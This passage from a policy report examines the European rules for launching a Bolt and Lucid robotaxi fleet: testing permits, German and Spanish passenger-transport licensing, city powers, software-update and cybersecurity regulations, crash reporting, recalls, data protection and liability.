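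| Switzerland | Permanent service possible | Not needed on approved routes | Cantons, under federal rules | Approved routes | No general number |
| Norway | Testing | Not always needed | Road administration | Set for each test | Set for each test |

Even where a country sets no fleet limit, the EU limit on small-series registrations still applies.

### The declaration of 8 June 2026

European governments know that these differences slow down testing. On 8 June 2026, transport ministers from 17 EU countries signed a joint declaration with Apostolos Tzitzikostas, the European commissioner for transport. They promised to work on common principles for approving tests and to coordinate their permit procedures, so that companies can run large tests across borders.

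According to Travel Tomorrow, the countries that signed the declaration are Germany, France, Italy, Poland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Austria, Czechia, Hungary, Croatia, Greece, Cyprus and Ireland. Spain did not sign. The declaration could therefore help Bolt move tests from Luxembourg into France or Germany, but it is less useful for the Madrid project, where the Lucid plan is supposed to begin.

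Press accounts differ on how much the ministers agreed to. China Daily wrote that the document established a common testing framework, while Travel Tomorrow described an agreement to work towards common principles and procedures. The second, more cautious description fits better with a declaration, which is a political promise and cannot change national traffic law. If Germany refused a company's application, the company could hardly go to court and demand a permit because Luxembourg had granted it one.

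Even if all 17 governments kept their promise, it would apply only to testing. A developer testing a van from Luxembourg City to Metz, in France, now needs permission from both countries and may have to describe the same safety driver, route and insurance in two files. Under a coordinated procedure, the developer might submit one file, and the two authorities might agree on one set of questions. To carry paying passengers without a driver, the developer would still have to follow each country's permanent rules.

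Cross-border tests would be useful for trucks, which regularly drive between countries, and for checking how a system handles different road signs. They matter less for a robotaxi, which operates in one city. Bolt would gain more from an agreement that a safety assessment completed in Luxembourg is also valid in Lyon.

### Would the EU need a new law?

The European Commission could lift the limit of 1,500 by amending the technical annexes on vehicle approval. An EU operating permit, however, would need a new law adopted by the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council.

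Most transport laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries in the Council, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The 17 signatories of the June declaration have about three-quarters of the population, so they could pass such a law in the Council even if every other country opposed it. But they might not all support it, since a minister who wants easier test permits may still object to the EU deciding which cars can drive without a human in Paris or Warsaw.

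The Commission's plans have so far focused on testing. In its March 2025 action plan for the car industry, it promised large cross-border test areas and said it would work towards more harmonised rules for automated vehicles. The June declaration continues that work but is not a legislative proposal. Even a proposal published early in 2027 would probably take two years or more to become law, and companies would then need time to apply, so Bolt should plan to launch in its first cities under national rules.

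Verne had begun separate permit talks with 11 cities in the EU, Britain and the Middle East by the time it opened in Zagreb, according to IntelliNews' *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb*. Uber launched a pilot in Munich in November, according to a headline in Autohaus' *Autonomes Fahren in Europa*. Each project gives one authority more experience but may also make it more attached to its own procedure.

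### One permit or many?

One argument for an EU operating permit is that it would reduce duplicated work. A car that recognises pedestrians in Lyon can also recognise them in Turin, so two authorities gain little from reading the same evidence on its cameras. Small countries may also lack engineers who can judge a complex driving system. If countries pooled their experts, they could examine each system more thoroughly, and companies would wait for one decision instead of several.

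A single permit would also make small cities more attractive. If a national application took the same staff six months whether it covered 50 cars or 2,000, a company would choose the largest markets first. Bolt already operates in many places that an American robotaxi company might ignore, and could bring robotaxis to them sooner if it did not have to apply again in each country.

National control has practical advantages too. Traffic rules, road signs and police signals differ between countries, and a local authority knows which junction floods or where children leave school. It also has to deal with the consequences when cars block an ambulance. De Tréglodé points to another conflict, between companies that want to serve profitable city centres and local authorities that would prefer robotaxis in suburbs and rural areas with poor public transport. This is a political choice about what the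 cars are for, so no technical test in Brussels could settle it.

Separate systems also let countries try different ideas. Croatia wrote its rules early, and a service with a small fleet has now tested them. If all 27 countries had needed to agree on one operating permit first, Zagreb might still have no service. A mistake in a common permit would also affect every country at once.

The EU could certify robotaxi operators much as it certifies airlines. An EU airline needs a certificate showing that it can operate safely, which other EU countries accept, but it must still get slots at busy airports. A similar certificate for robotaxi operators could cover Bolt's remote staff, training, maintenance and incident handling. Countries and cities would still decide which streets the cars could use, how many could run and under what conditions. This would remove much of the repeated work without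 forcing a city to accept a fleet it does not want.

It would also require countries to trust each other's inspectors. They already do this for cars, since an approval from Sweden allows a Lucid to be registered in Spain. But an authority can inspect a car's design before it leaves the factory, while the quality of a control room depends on how many people are working there at any given time. If Bolt held an Estonian certificate and ran a poor service in Zagreb, the Croatian authorities would need the power to stop it without waiting for the Estonian authorities to act.

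## Taxi and private-hire licences and the powers of cities

Even with EU approval and permission to drive itself through central Munich, a robotaxi cannot carry paying passengers until Bolt has a passenger-transport licence from a national, regional or city authority. These authorities mainly assess the business, including whether it is reliable and solvent, what it charges, and where its cars wait between rides. In some places they also consider how many taxis the city already has.

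### From booking platform to carrier

Bolt's app currently finds passengers for drivers and fleet companies, who usually hold the taxi or private-hire licences. Whether a platform needs its own licence depends largely on how much of the ride it controls.

The EU Court of Justice also based its 2017 ruling against Uber in Spain on control. The drivers could not have found their passengers without the app, and Uber set the maximum fare, collected the money and could exclude drivers. The court concluded that this "decisive influence" made Uber a transport company. In 2020 the court treated Star Taxi App, a Romanian company, as an online intermediary instead. The company charged licensed taxi drivers a monthly subscription but did not set their fares.

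Bolt's current business lies between these two cases. With its own robotaxis, Bolt would have more control than Uber did, and there would be no independent driver to count as the carrier.

Germany's Passenger Transport Act (*Personenbeförderungsgesetz (PBefG)*, Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1961) similarly distinguishes intermediaries, which need no licence, from carriers, which do. A company that controls both the booking and the ride counts as a carrier. The licence holder must normally run the service in its own name, on its own responsibility and for its own account. The act also disregards company structures that could be used to avoid these duties, so Bolt could not put 1,000 cars into a licensed shell company and still call itself a platform. It could supply cars to a genuine fleet company, but that company would have to run the business and bear its risks.

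The act does not cover rides in passenger cars that are free or cost no more per kilometre than the official mileage allowance for business trips. Moia's free pilot in Hamburg therefore shows little about whether a commercial driverless service can get a licence.

### Germany: four possible licences

The act is in force, and parliament last amended it in February 2026. It has no category for robotaxis, but four existing categories could cover them.

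| Licence | What it allows | Fares | Can the authority limit numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (section 47) | Rides hailed in the street, taken from a rank or booked | Set locally | Yes, to protect a working taxi service |
| Private hire (section 49) | Booked rides in which the customer hires the whole car | Set by the company, but the authority can impose a minimum | No |
| Pooled rides (section 50) | Booked rides shared by passengers going the same way | Set by the company, above a minimum | Yes, if the service would make traffic less efficient |
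| On-demand public transport (section 44) | Booked, shared rides within a set area, as part of the public network | Based on public transport fares | Through local transport planning |

The private-hire licence is closest to what Bolt sells now. A taxi licence would let the cars use ranks, but Bolt would have to carry anyone within the local area at the set fare, including people without its app. Private-hire operators may not rent out seats individually, according to Stadt Bielefeld's guidance for operators, *Hinweise für den Verkehr mit Mietwagen*, so Bolt would need a different licence to offer a cheaper shared ride.

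Parliament created the two shared-ride categories in 2021. Few companies use the commercial one, though it might seem a natural fit for Bolt. In a study for the federal government, *Evaluation des Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Personenbeförderungsrechts*, Reuter, Magdolen and colleagues (2025) counted about 130 on-demand services at the beginning of 2025. Most of those with one of the new licences belonged to public transport, while commercial pooling appeared "largely insignificant". Experts told the researchers that subsidised services, taxis and private hire left little room for a profitable business. Driverless cars could change this by lowering the cost of each ride.

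### Who grants the licence, and on what conditions

The licensing authority is usually the city or district where the company is based, though Berlin uses a state office. IHK's *Informationen für angehende Unternehmer im Taxen- und Mietwagenverkehr* (2019), a chamber of commerce guide, lists personal reliability and sound finances among the requirements. The company or its manager must also have professional knowledge of the trade. As the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note, the business must be based in Germany, so Bolt could not apply from Tallinn.

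A large company can easily meet the financial test. A taxi or private-hire firm needs equity of €2,250 for its first car and €1,250 for each further one, or about €1.25 million for 1,000 cars. Bolt would also have to keep the authority informed about individual cars. For example, the vehicle-exchange form in Kreis Warendorf, a rural district, has fields for each car's registration, manufacturer, identification number and number of seats.

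The authority normally has three months to decide and can extend this by up to three more. If it does not refuse in time, the licence counts as granted. This makes the passenger licence more predictable than the German vehicle permit, which has no such deadline.

A city that issues the licences can restrict pooled rides to certain areas or times and add requirements on accessibility, emissions and working conditions. In urban traffic, it must also set a quota for how many trips passengers share. The authorities surveyed by Reuter and colleagues used these powers intensively but lacked experience in setting and monitoring the pooling quota. Of the 32 authorities asked about commercial pooling, only 12 answered, so practice elsewhere may differ.

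Cities have less control over private hire. They can set minimum fares, but they cannot refuse an application because there are already too many cars. A city worried about congestion therefore has the least control over the licence that suits Bolt best. If the city set demanding conditions for pooled rides, Bolt could offer private hire instead.

If a service fits none of the categories, the authority can license it under the rules for the category it most closely resembles, provided this does not conflict with public transport interests. It can also grant exemptions for up to five years to test new types of transport or vehicle. Bolt would probably do best to apply for a private-hire licence with a few specific exemptions, because the authority would then be judging a familiar type of business.

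Drivers of taxis and private-hire cars need a personal permit as well as an ordinary driving licence. A driverless car has nobody to hold this permit, but Bolt's drivers would need one whenever they carried passengers in a dual-mode car. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste suggest that the German rules for keepers and technical supervision already cover most of what a passenger licence requires. That may be true of staff competence, but the rules do not cover fares or the duty to serve people without an app.

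### Returning to base without a driver

A German private-hire car must return to its operator's base after each ride unless it has already received another booking. The rule keeps these cars from waiting at stations and hotels for customers, as taxis do. It binds the operator, so it still applies when the car has no driver.

Suppose a robotaxi drops off a passenger in Munich, eight kilometres from its depot, and has no further booking. It must set off for the depot at once, even if there is an empty parking space beside it. If a customer books after three kilometres, the car can turn round. A busy car would often receive its next booking before it reached the depot, so Bitkom overstates the problem when it argues that the rule forces autonomous cars to drive back empty after every trip.

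The return journeys could still add a lot of empty driving. If each of 1,000 cars started back five times a day and drove four kilometres each time before its next booking, the fleet would cover 20,000 empty kilometres daily. That would be a tenth of the fleet's driving if each car covered 200 kilometres a day. Using several depots would shorten the journeys, and in large municipalities the authority can approve other places for cars to return to.

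The rule on bookings also needs interpretation, because an operator may accept only orders that arrive at its place of business, and Bolt's software would probably assign cars automatically from remote servers. Bitkom wants the law to clarify that no employee has to accept each order manually. This change seems harmless, since the authority could check an electronic record more easily than a dispatcher's notes.

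In July 2026 a Bavarian court refused to suspend the withdrawal of a company's private-hire licences, and VG Ansbach's *Widerruf von Erlaubnissen zum Verkehr mit Mietwagen* (2026) establishes that systematic breaches of the return rule can make an operator unreliable. Taxi Times reported that a Berlin court upheld the withdrawal of licences from a firm with ten cars that had neither offices nor reserved parking. Bolt would need real depots from the first day. It would also need to take particular care with its software, because one wrong setting could make every car break the return rule, and a court would find it hard to treat that as an isolated mistake.

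### Spain: one private-hire licence for every 30 taxis

In Spain, cities or metropolitan bodies usually license taxis, while the regions issue private-hire licences. Under the national rule, a region should refuse new private-hire licences if they would bring the total above one for every 30 taxis. A region with delegated powers may apply a less restrictive ratio.

Madrid and Catalonia already have several times more private-hire cars than this ratio allows. Spain eased its limits in 2009, and companies applied for thousands of licences before the government restored the limits in 2015. Many of them had to go to court to win their licences. The ratio therefore restricts newcomers much more than the companies that already hold licences.

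In 2018 Spain's government limited national private-hire licences to journeys between municipalities. Existing holders could continue to serve cities for four years, and the regions gained the power to regulate urban rides after that. Madrid let existing operators continue, while Catalonia imposed more conditions. In 2025 several Catalan parties introduced a bill to restrict urban services further. A national licence that covers a ride from Barcelona to Girona may therefore not cover one within Barcelona.

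### The 2023 ruling on Barcelona

In 2018, Barcelona's metropolitan authority began requiring private-hire companies to hold a second licence for urban rides, and it limited those licences to one for every 30 taxis. Private-hire companies challenged both rules, and the case reached the EU Court of Justice as C-50/21.

On 8 June 2023 the court accepted that a city may require a second licence. The conditions must be objective, non-discriminatory and known in advance, and the city must not repeat another authority's checks. But the court rejected the limit of one private-hire licence for every 30 taxis. A city may restrict private hire to manage traffic, public space and pollution, but not to protect the income of taxi businesses. The authority had not shown that its ratio was suitable or necessary for the legitimate aims. It could, for example, have restricted the cars at certain times or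 in certain streets.

This ruling is consistent with the Uber case. Transport is excluded from the EU's general freedom to provide services, so Spain could require Uber to have a licence. A company can still rely on its freedom to establish a business in another member state, and a country needs a good reason to restrict that freedom. Bolt could rely on it if it set up a robotaxi company in Barcelona.

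Suppose a city found that robotaxis drove half their distance empty and delayed buses near the main station. It could probably ban them from stopping there at rush hour, and might be able to defend a limit on fleet size if milder measures failed. If it set the same limit to stop taxi drivers losing a fifth of their income, it would probably lose in court.

The ruling concerned Barcelona's own regulation and did not abolish the national ratio, though its reasoning makes the ratio much harder to defend. Soon afterwards, the Spanish government declared taxis a service of public interest and linked new private-hire licences to air quality, traffic and the use of public space, which are closer to the reasons the court accepts. Bolt might win a dispute over a refusal, but that could take years, and ordering 1,000 cars on the assumption that new licences will follow would be risky.

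### What 1,000 cars would need in Madrid or Barcelona

Each private-hire car needs its own licence, so a fleet of 1,000 cars needs 1,000 licences. Under the national ratio of one private-hire licence for every 30 taxis, that many licences would require 30,000 taxis.

| Area | Taxis, approximately | Private-hire licences at 1 to 30 | Shortfall for 1,000 cars, even if none were in use |
|---|---|---|---|
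| Madrid | 15,700 | 523 | 477 |
| Barcelona | 10,500 | 350 | 650 |

Existing companies already hold more licences than the ratio allows, so Bolt could expect no new ones if the ratio were strictly applied. It could instead buy existing licences and replace the human-driven cars attached to them with Lucids, which would leave the total number of private-hire cars unchanged. At an assumed price of €50,000 each, 1,000 licences would cost €50 million.

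Working with companies that already have licences would be cheaper. Bolt could lease the robotaxis to them and send them bookings through its app, much as it works with fleets now. The licence holders would be the legal carriers and would want a share of the income. This arrangement would also make it harder for Bolt to run the fleet itself, as it plans to. Taxi licences seem a worse choice for a fleet of this size, because local rules usually limit how many one owner may hold.

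Another problem with all these options is that the Spanish licence is for hiring a car "with driver" (*con conductor*). Bolt could use it for supervised rides, but a regional authority could object that it does not cover a car with an empty driver's seat. The Spanish traffic authority could permit a driverless test without settling that question. Before buying any licences, Bolt should ask the region for a written decision or a change in the rules. Otherwise it might spend €50 million on licences and still have to employ drivers for 1,000 cars.

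### What a city can decide

Few EU cities can veto robotaxis the way Transport for London can. Powers over robotaxis are divided among cities' licensing, traffic and planning departments, and some belong to a regional or national government.

| Matter | What the city can decide | What it can only influence |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Taxi licences in many cities, and private-hire licences where it is the authority | Licences that a region issues, such as private hire in Madrid |
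| Stopping places | Taxi ranks, loading bays and stopping bans on its own streets, within national traffic law | Pick-ups on private land, such as a shopping centre car park |
| Charging | Use of public land, and planning decisions where it is the planning authority | The electricity grid and the choice of private depot |
| Access zones | Pedestrian areas, bus lanes and low-emission zones, within national law | Motorways and roads under another authority |
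| Driverless operation | Usually nothing, unless it also has the role of traffic authority | Operating areas and test routes, through consultation |
| Approval of the car | Nothing | EU rules, by lobbying or providing evidence |

Control of the kerb may give a city influence over Bolt even if it has no power over the company's licence. The city could offer convenient stopping places in return for trip data or fewer empty journeys. A large fleet would need many of these places. If each of 1,000 robotaxis made 20 trips a day, with a tenth of those trips in the busiest hour, the fleet would make 2,000 trips in that hour. At one minute to pick up each passenger and one to drop them off, the cars would spend 4,000 minutes at the kerb. Even if they arrived evenly, they would fill about 67 stopping places for the whole hour.

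Charging gives a city less influence. If each car drove 200 kilometres a day and used 0.2 kWh per kilometre, the same fleet would use 40,000 kWh daily. About fifty 50 kW chargers could supply this if each ran for 16 hours. Bolt could put them in a few private depots, although it would still need planning permission and enough power from the grid. Low-emission zones would hardly restrict the fleet either, because Lucid's cars are electric. A city that wanted fewer cars in its centre would have to use rules based on traffic or space.

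### ADACities: 39 responses and no permits

Many cities want to help shape robotaxi services before companies arrive. On 23 June 2026 the European Commission launched Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities, or ADACities, to move Level 4 vehicles from isolated trials to larger fleets. Connected Automated Driving's *ADACities Call for Expression of Interest Published* (2026) lists robotaxis, public transport shuttles and advanced point-to-point driving as the initiative's three areas.

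By 4 December the European Commission had received 39 expressions of interest from city-led partnerships. Some already had experience with automated passenger services, while others were still preparing routes and tests. According to the Commission's *European cities set out ambitions for autonomous mobility under ADACities*, many wanted vehicles that would complement public transport, and they cared as much about accessibility, fares and reliable connections as about the cars' performance. The obstacles they named included differing national approval procedures and the difficulty of paying for services after a trial ends.

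An expression of interest gives no legal permission, and the Commission has not presented selection for the programme as a substitute for it. The next step is a funding call, open until 16 February 2027, under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Cities that did not respond to the first call can also apply. A chosen city might get money and contacts, but a company operating there would still need all the usual permissions.

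Work on common permit procedures is part of the separate cross-border test programme behind the ministers' June declaration. The European Commission (2026) describes one workstream on permitting and approval and another on practical deployment. It also plans €20 million for digital infrastructure for autonomous driving.

ADACities is small compared with Bolt's plan. Participating cities will aim for fleets of at least 100 vehicles by 2030, according to the European Commission's *Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities (ADACities) Initiative to bring autonomous driving technology* (2026). If each of the 39 partnerships represented one city with exactly 100 vehicles, the total would be 3,900, less than a sixth of the Lucid fleet.

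Partnerships must also have European carmakers and technology "at the core", though they may include foreign companies. Bolt qualifies as European, but an American car with American driving software fits this condition poorly. A Stellantis vehicle would be easier to present as European, although the one in Bolt's Luxembourg pilot uses Chinese software.

### Taxi firms, public transport and robotaxi companies

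Taxiverband Deutschland's *Personenbeförderungsgesetz* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, calls for protecting the special status of taxis and private hire and reducing bureaucracy for both. It does not mention robotaxis, but the argument applies to them. German taxis have to accept unprofitable short trips and charge regulated fares. If Bolt could operate only in the busiest districts and at the busiest hours, taxis might lose the income that pays for the rest of their service.

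A city can deal with this without protecting every taxi business. It can pay for unprofitable night services, or require any company that wants a taxi's privileges to accept a taxi's duties. Reuter and colleagues found that on-demand services had not taken much business from taxis or conventional public transport, but most of the services they studied were small, publicly organised and driven by people, so the finding is only weak reassurance about robotaxis. A commercial fleet of 1,000 cars could have a very different effect.

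Public transport bodies and cities are also concerned about how automated vehicles will fit into local transport. Eurocities, a network of large cities, wants them to connect with public transport, for example by taking people from the outskirts to metro stations. ERTICO, a partnership for transport technology, reports that cities consistently ask for shuttles, feeder services and urban deliveries, and are less interested in products that companies develop before looking for somewhere to use them. Bolt's plan is open to this criticism because it starts with a number of cars.

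The same robotaxi could feed a metro line during the day and replace a nearly empty bus at night, as Bolt might argue, but a ride across the city centre may earn more than a short trip to a suburban station. If cities want feeder services, they will probably have to pay for them or make them a condition of a public contract. Replacing a frequent, well-used bus with cars would use more road space for the same journeys.

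Robotaxi companies and their suppliers want fewer rules designed around drivers. Bitkom would abolish the return-to-base duty for autonomous cars and make the operator responsible for the tasks that drivers now perform. It also suggests a separate passenger-transport law for these cars. Making the operator responsible is sensible, since passengers still need help after an accident or when they leave a phone in the car. But if Germany abolished the return rule without replacing it, hundreds of empty cars could wait in the busiest streets. Cities could instead approve waiting places near likely customers and limit how far cars drive empty, which would save energy and limit robotaxis' use of the kerb.

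Momenta Europe's *(Teil)-kommerzielle Personenbeförderung für autonome Fahrzeuge innerhalb der Level-4 Erprobungsphase ermöglichen* (2026) asks Germany to allow at least partly commercial passenger services during Level 4 testing. Charging a fare does not make a supervised car more dangerous, and Zagreb and London already have paid rides with a person at the wheel, though critics could object that customers should not pay to take part in an experiment. Germany could allow paid rides with clear information for passengers and a trained safety driver, and let road safety authorities decide whether to remove that driver.

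## Duties after launch: updates, incident reports, data and insurance

Lucid and Bolt could lose any of their permissions after the cars enter service. The EU approval covers a particular version of the driving software, the safety certificates expire, and authorities can restrict or stop the fleet after a crash. Suppose Lucid holds the approvals and Bolt owns the cars, and a year after launch they want to change how the cars behave at junctions.

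### One update, from code to fleet

Suppose the cars in Madrid wait for a seven-second gap before turning left across oncoming traffic. Queues form behind them, so Nvidia and Bolt write an update that lets the cars turn with a five-second gap. If oncoming traffic is travelling at 50 km/h, the nearest vehicle could then be 69 metres away instead of 97. Both gaps are longer than the EU rules require.

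UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since January 2021, sets the procedure for software updates. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its "software update management system", meaning its procedures for assessing, recording and delivering updates. The certificate lasts up to three years, according to Intecs Solutions (2021). The software company itemis points out that the rules cover updates made in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

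Before releasing any update, Lucid must assess whether the approval file would need changing, whether the earlier test results still cover the car, and whether any changed function affects the approval. The earlier results may not cover the junction update. They show that the software can judge a seven-second gap, but it may misjudge the speed of a motorcycle only five seconds away. Lucid should therefore apply to extend the approval, even though the new gap is legal.

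| Update | Likely effect on the approval |
|---|---|
| A new music app on the cabin screen | None, but Lucid records the assessment |
| Gentler braking at traffic lights | None if the test results still hold, otherwise an extension |
| Shorter gaps at junctions | Extension, probably with new tests |
| Driving in snow | Extension, with new tests and a wider operational design domain (ODD) |
| New sensors and the software to use them | Extension or a new approval of the driving system |

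The manufacturer first judges whether a software change is minor. An authority could hardly examine every patch, but a company in a hurry has a reason to call a change minor. The authority can check Lucid's records. Each car carries a software identification number for the approved system, and UL, a testing company, says this number can be read from the vehicle to find the approval status of its software. The certificate for the driving system also lists the software, so an inspector could notice an unapproved version.

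Even after an extension, national law may restrict installing the new software on cars that are already registered. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed harmonising these laws as an open problem. Germany, for example, requires KBA's approval before a changed car with a national operating permit goes back into use. The European Commission lets the manufacturer obtain a separate approval for software meant for older cars, and the approval authority should avoid repeating tests where it can. This would help if Lucid changed the sensors on new cars while thousands of older ones stayed in service.

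When Lucid releases an update, each car must check that the update comes from a genuine source and have enough power to finish installing it. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or stay in a safe state. Bolt could install updates overnight in its depots.

UN Regulation 156 does not require a gradual release, but Bolt would be wise to update a few cars first, because a bad update could stop the whole fleet at once. However, a few cars would take a long time to reveal a rare danger. Suppose the shorter gap caused one injury crash per million left turns, and each car made 50 such turns a day. The first crash would take 200 days, on average, in a trial with 100 cars, and about 13 days with 1,500 cars. Engineers would therefore have to look for near misses during the trial, such as oncoming drivers braking hard.

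The same procedure can delay an urgent fix, because new code that affects the approval has to wait for the authority. But Bolt does not need an extension to stop using the cars or plan routes that avoid left turns. It should have such restrictions ready before each release.

### Protecting the fleet from attack

UN Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, became compulsory in the EU for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new registrations two years later, as Zastrow's timetable shows. Lucid would need another certificate, also valid for up to three years, for how it manages cyber risks. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that the requirements closely match ISO 21434, an industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

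The manufacturer must identify possible attacks, protect the car against them and test the protection. It must also cover risks from suppliers and service providers. After launch, it must watch for new attacks, respond within a reasonable time and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the response or the reports are inadequate.

A robotaxi's security depends as much on the servers and the control room as on the car. Someone who breaks into one Lucid can misuse only that car, but an attacker with access to Bolt's control room might send false requests to hundreds. Remote staff cannot drive the cars, which would limit the damage, but an attacker could still stop the whole fleet at rush hour. Lucid's file would therefore need evidence about Bolt's passwords, staff access and servers, none of which Lucid controls.

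### One crash, from recording to report

Three weeks after the update, a robotaxi turns left in Madrid and hits a motorcyclist, who breaks a leg. The car stops, and Bolt's remote staff call an ambulance.

The driving system must record certain events whenever it is active, including the start of emergency braking or steering, a collision, a failure, a minimal risk manoeuvre, and any exchange with remote staff. For each event it stores the reason, the date, the position, the time to within a second and the software version, so investigators could establish that the car was running the new software. The data must survive a severe impact and remain readable if the main power supply fails.

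The record's compulsory entries contain no camera images, so they would show when the car began to brake but not whether it had detected the motorcycle. The ordinary crash recorder adds details such as speed and braking. For any other data, investigators would depend on sensor logs that Bolt or Nvidia had decided to keep.

The other weakness is storage. The Commission recommends room for 2,500 time-stamped entries, enough for six months at about 14 a day. A busy robotaxi producing 25 a day would fill the memory in 100 days and then overwrite the oldest entries. Bolt should copy the data immediately after any crash.

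Germany's Road Traffic Act also requires the vehicle's keeper to store data after accidents and near misses, including speed, weather and the quality of the network connection. An injured person can demand the data needed for a claim.

Lucid, as manufacturer, has to report to the approval authorities, the market surveillance authorities (which check products already on sale) and the Commission:

| What happened | Deadline |
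|---|---|
| A crash in which someone needs medical help, an airbag opens or damage exceeds a threshold | Without delay |
| Problems that Lucid must fix, such as driving outside the ODD or failing to stop safely | One month |
| Lost connections, cyberattacks, misuse by passengers and maintenance problems | Yearly report |

Because the motorcyclist broke a leg, Lucid must report the crash without delay, whoever caused it. The regulation does not set a deadline in hours or give a figure for the damage threshold. Bolt would know about the crash first, so its contract with Lucid should set a much shorter deadline for notifying Lucid, perhaps one hour.

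The yearly report goes first to the authority that granted the approval, which shares it with the other authorities. It gives totals per hour or kilometre and must show that the cars are as safe in service as the approval tests suggested. Authorities may ask for the underlying data, and they will need it because an average can hide a problem. If an update doubled the number of crashes on left turns, which had caused 5% of all crashes, the total would rise by only 5%.

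EU law requires independent safety investigations of serious aviation and rail accidents, but has no equivalent for cars. After a robotaxi crash in Madrid, police would look for an offence and the approval authority would assess whether the vehicle type was still safe. Neither has to publish lessons for other robotaxi companies. A shared European accident database would partly fill this gap, and would be most useful to authorities that have seen few of these crashes.

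### Restriction, suspension and recall

If Lucid finds that the update caused the crash, it must fix the cars and inform the authorities without waiting for an order. It could restore the old software over the air, which would count as a recall even if no car went to a workshop.

If Lucid does too little, authorities can step in under the EU's framework regulation on vehicle approval, now in force. Any member state can examine a car it suspects of being dangerous, regardless of which country approved it. It can order a correction, stop further sales and registrations, or require a recall, and it must tell the Commission and the other member states. If another country objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. If it was, it applies across the EU. Only the authority that granted the approval can withdraw it.

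The Commission can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle. For a year's small series of 1,500 cars, the maximum fine would be €45 million.

These procedures can take weeks or months. Authorities can act faster through national permission to drive without a human. A German state authority can suspend an operating area, Croatia must ban a type that substantially endangers safety, and a Spanish authority could halt a test. Bolt could therefore hold a valid EU approval and a taxi licence and still be unable to run any of its cars. After the Madrid crash, a sensible first step would be to ban left turns across traffic, since the evidence concerns only that manoeuvre.

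### Cameras and personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers images that can identify people, such as those showing faces or number plates. It will apply to Bolt as soon as its first cars collect data in Madrid, well before they carry passengers.

A robotaxi cannot ask every pedestrian for consent to be filmed, so Bolt would probably rely on its "legitimate interest" in driving safely, which it must weigh against the interests of the people it films. Filming to help the car brake is easy to justify, but keeping the images for years to train software is harder. To do that, Bolt would have to show that it needs the images, limit how long it keeps them and blur faces where this does not make the training less effective. It must also tell people about the filming, for instance with a notice on the car that links to more detail.

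Filming public streets on this scale requires a written risk assessment beforehand. Bolt also needs a valid legal basis for sending any images to Nvidia or Lucid in the United States. Bolt's head office is in Estonia, so the Estonian data protection authority would probably lead on cross-border cases, in cooperation with the Spanish authority. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

Remote staff must be able to see the cabin, but this does not oblige Bolt to record every ride. Bolt could turn on the live video only when a passenger calls or the car detects a problem, and save it only after an incident. Continuous sound recording would be much harder to justify, since passengers talk about private matters. Trip records also need careful handling, because locations and times can reveal where someone lives or which clinic they visit.

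Insurers want wide access to some of this data. Allianz's *The future of safe and sustainable mobility* argues that access to safety-critical data must remain "unrestricted". Unrestricted access is reasonable for data from the seconds around a crash, which an injured person may need to prove a claim, but it would be excessive for a passenger's travel history.

### How far the AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act is in force, but most of its duties for "high-risk" AI do not apply directly to driving systems, because the Act lists cars covered by EU type-approval separately. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Lucid would therefore meet these requirements through a future change to the driving-system regulation and would not need a second certificate under the AI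 Act.

This prevents two authorities from assessing the same software under different rules. But "take into account" leaves the Commission a lot of freedom, and the current driving-system rules contain little guidance on how developers should choose training data.

The exception covers the car's safety systems, but not everything Bolt does with AI. A chatbot that answers passengers must make clear that it is a machine. Software that assigns work to remote staff or rates their performance could be classed as high-risk, which would give Bolt duties as an employer.

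### Who pays the motorcyclist

EU law requires insurance for every car, with or without a driver. Countries must require cover of at least either €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per victim for injuries, plus €1.3 million per accident for property damage. The motorcyclist can claim directly from Bolt's insurer without having to work out whether Lucid, Nvidia or Bolt made the mistake.

National law determines when the insurer must pay. In Germany, the keeper is liable for injuries that a car causes even if nobody was careless. Germany kept this principle when it reformed its traffic law in 2017 and 2021. For a car driving itself, this liability is capped at €10 million for injuries in one accident, twice the ordinary limit. The insurance must also cover the remote technical supervision.

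Spanish law has traditionally started from the driver's liability, which fits a driverless car badly. Bolt should agree with its insurer and the Spanish authorities on who is liable in the driver's place before it runs cars with nobody in the front seat. In Britain, the insurer pays when a listed self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

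A new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, will help injured people and their insurers claim from manufacturers. As of 5 December, it has been adopted but does not yet apply. It will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The first Lucid robotaxi will arrive after that date, so the new rules should cover the whole fleet.

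The directive treats software as a product, so Nvidia could be liable for a defective driving program alongside Lucid, which would be liable for the complete car. Bolt could also be liable if it developed part of the software or substantially modified the car. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates it controls or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

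| Claim against | What the motorcyclist must show | Limit on compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt as keeper, under German law | The car's operation caused the injury | €10 million for all injuries in the accident |
| Lucid or Nvidia, under the new directive | A defect caused the injury | None |
| Any company that was careless | Its fault caused the injury | Normally none |

An injured person without access to the code would find it difficult to prove a defect in trained software. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The company may try to disprove a presumed defect. EU approval alone does not protect it, since an approved car can still be defective.

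The directive compensates only natural persons, so Bolt could not use it to claim for its own damaged cars or lost income. Bolt would need a contract with Lucid and Nvidia to recover those losses.

### Insuring the fleet: Waymo and Allianz

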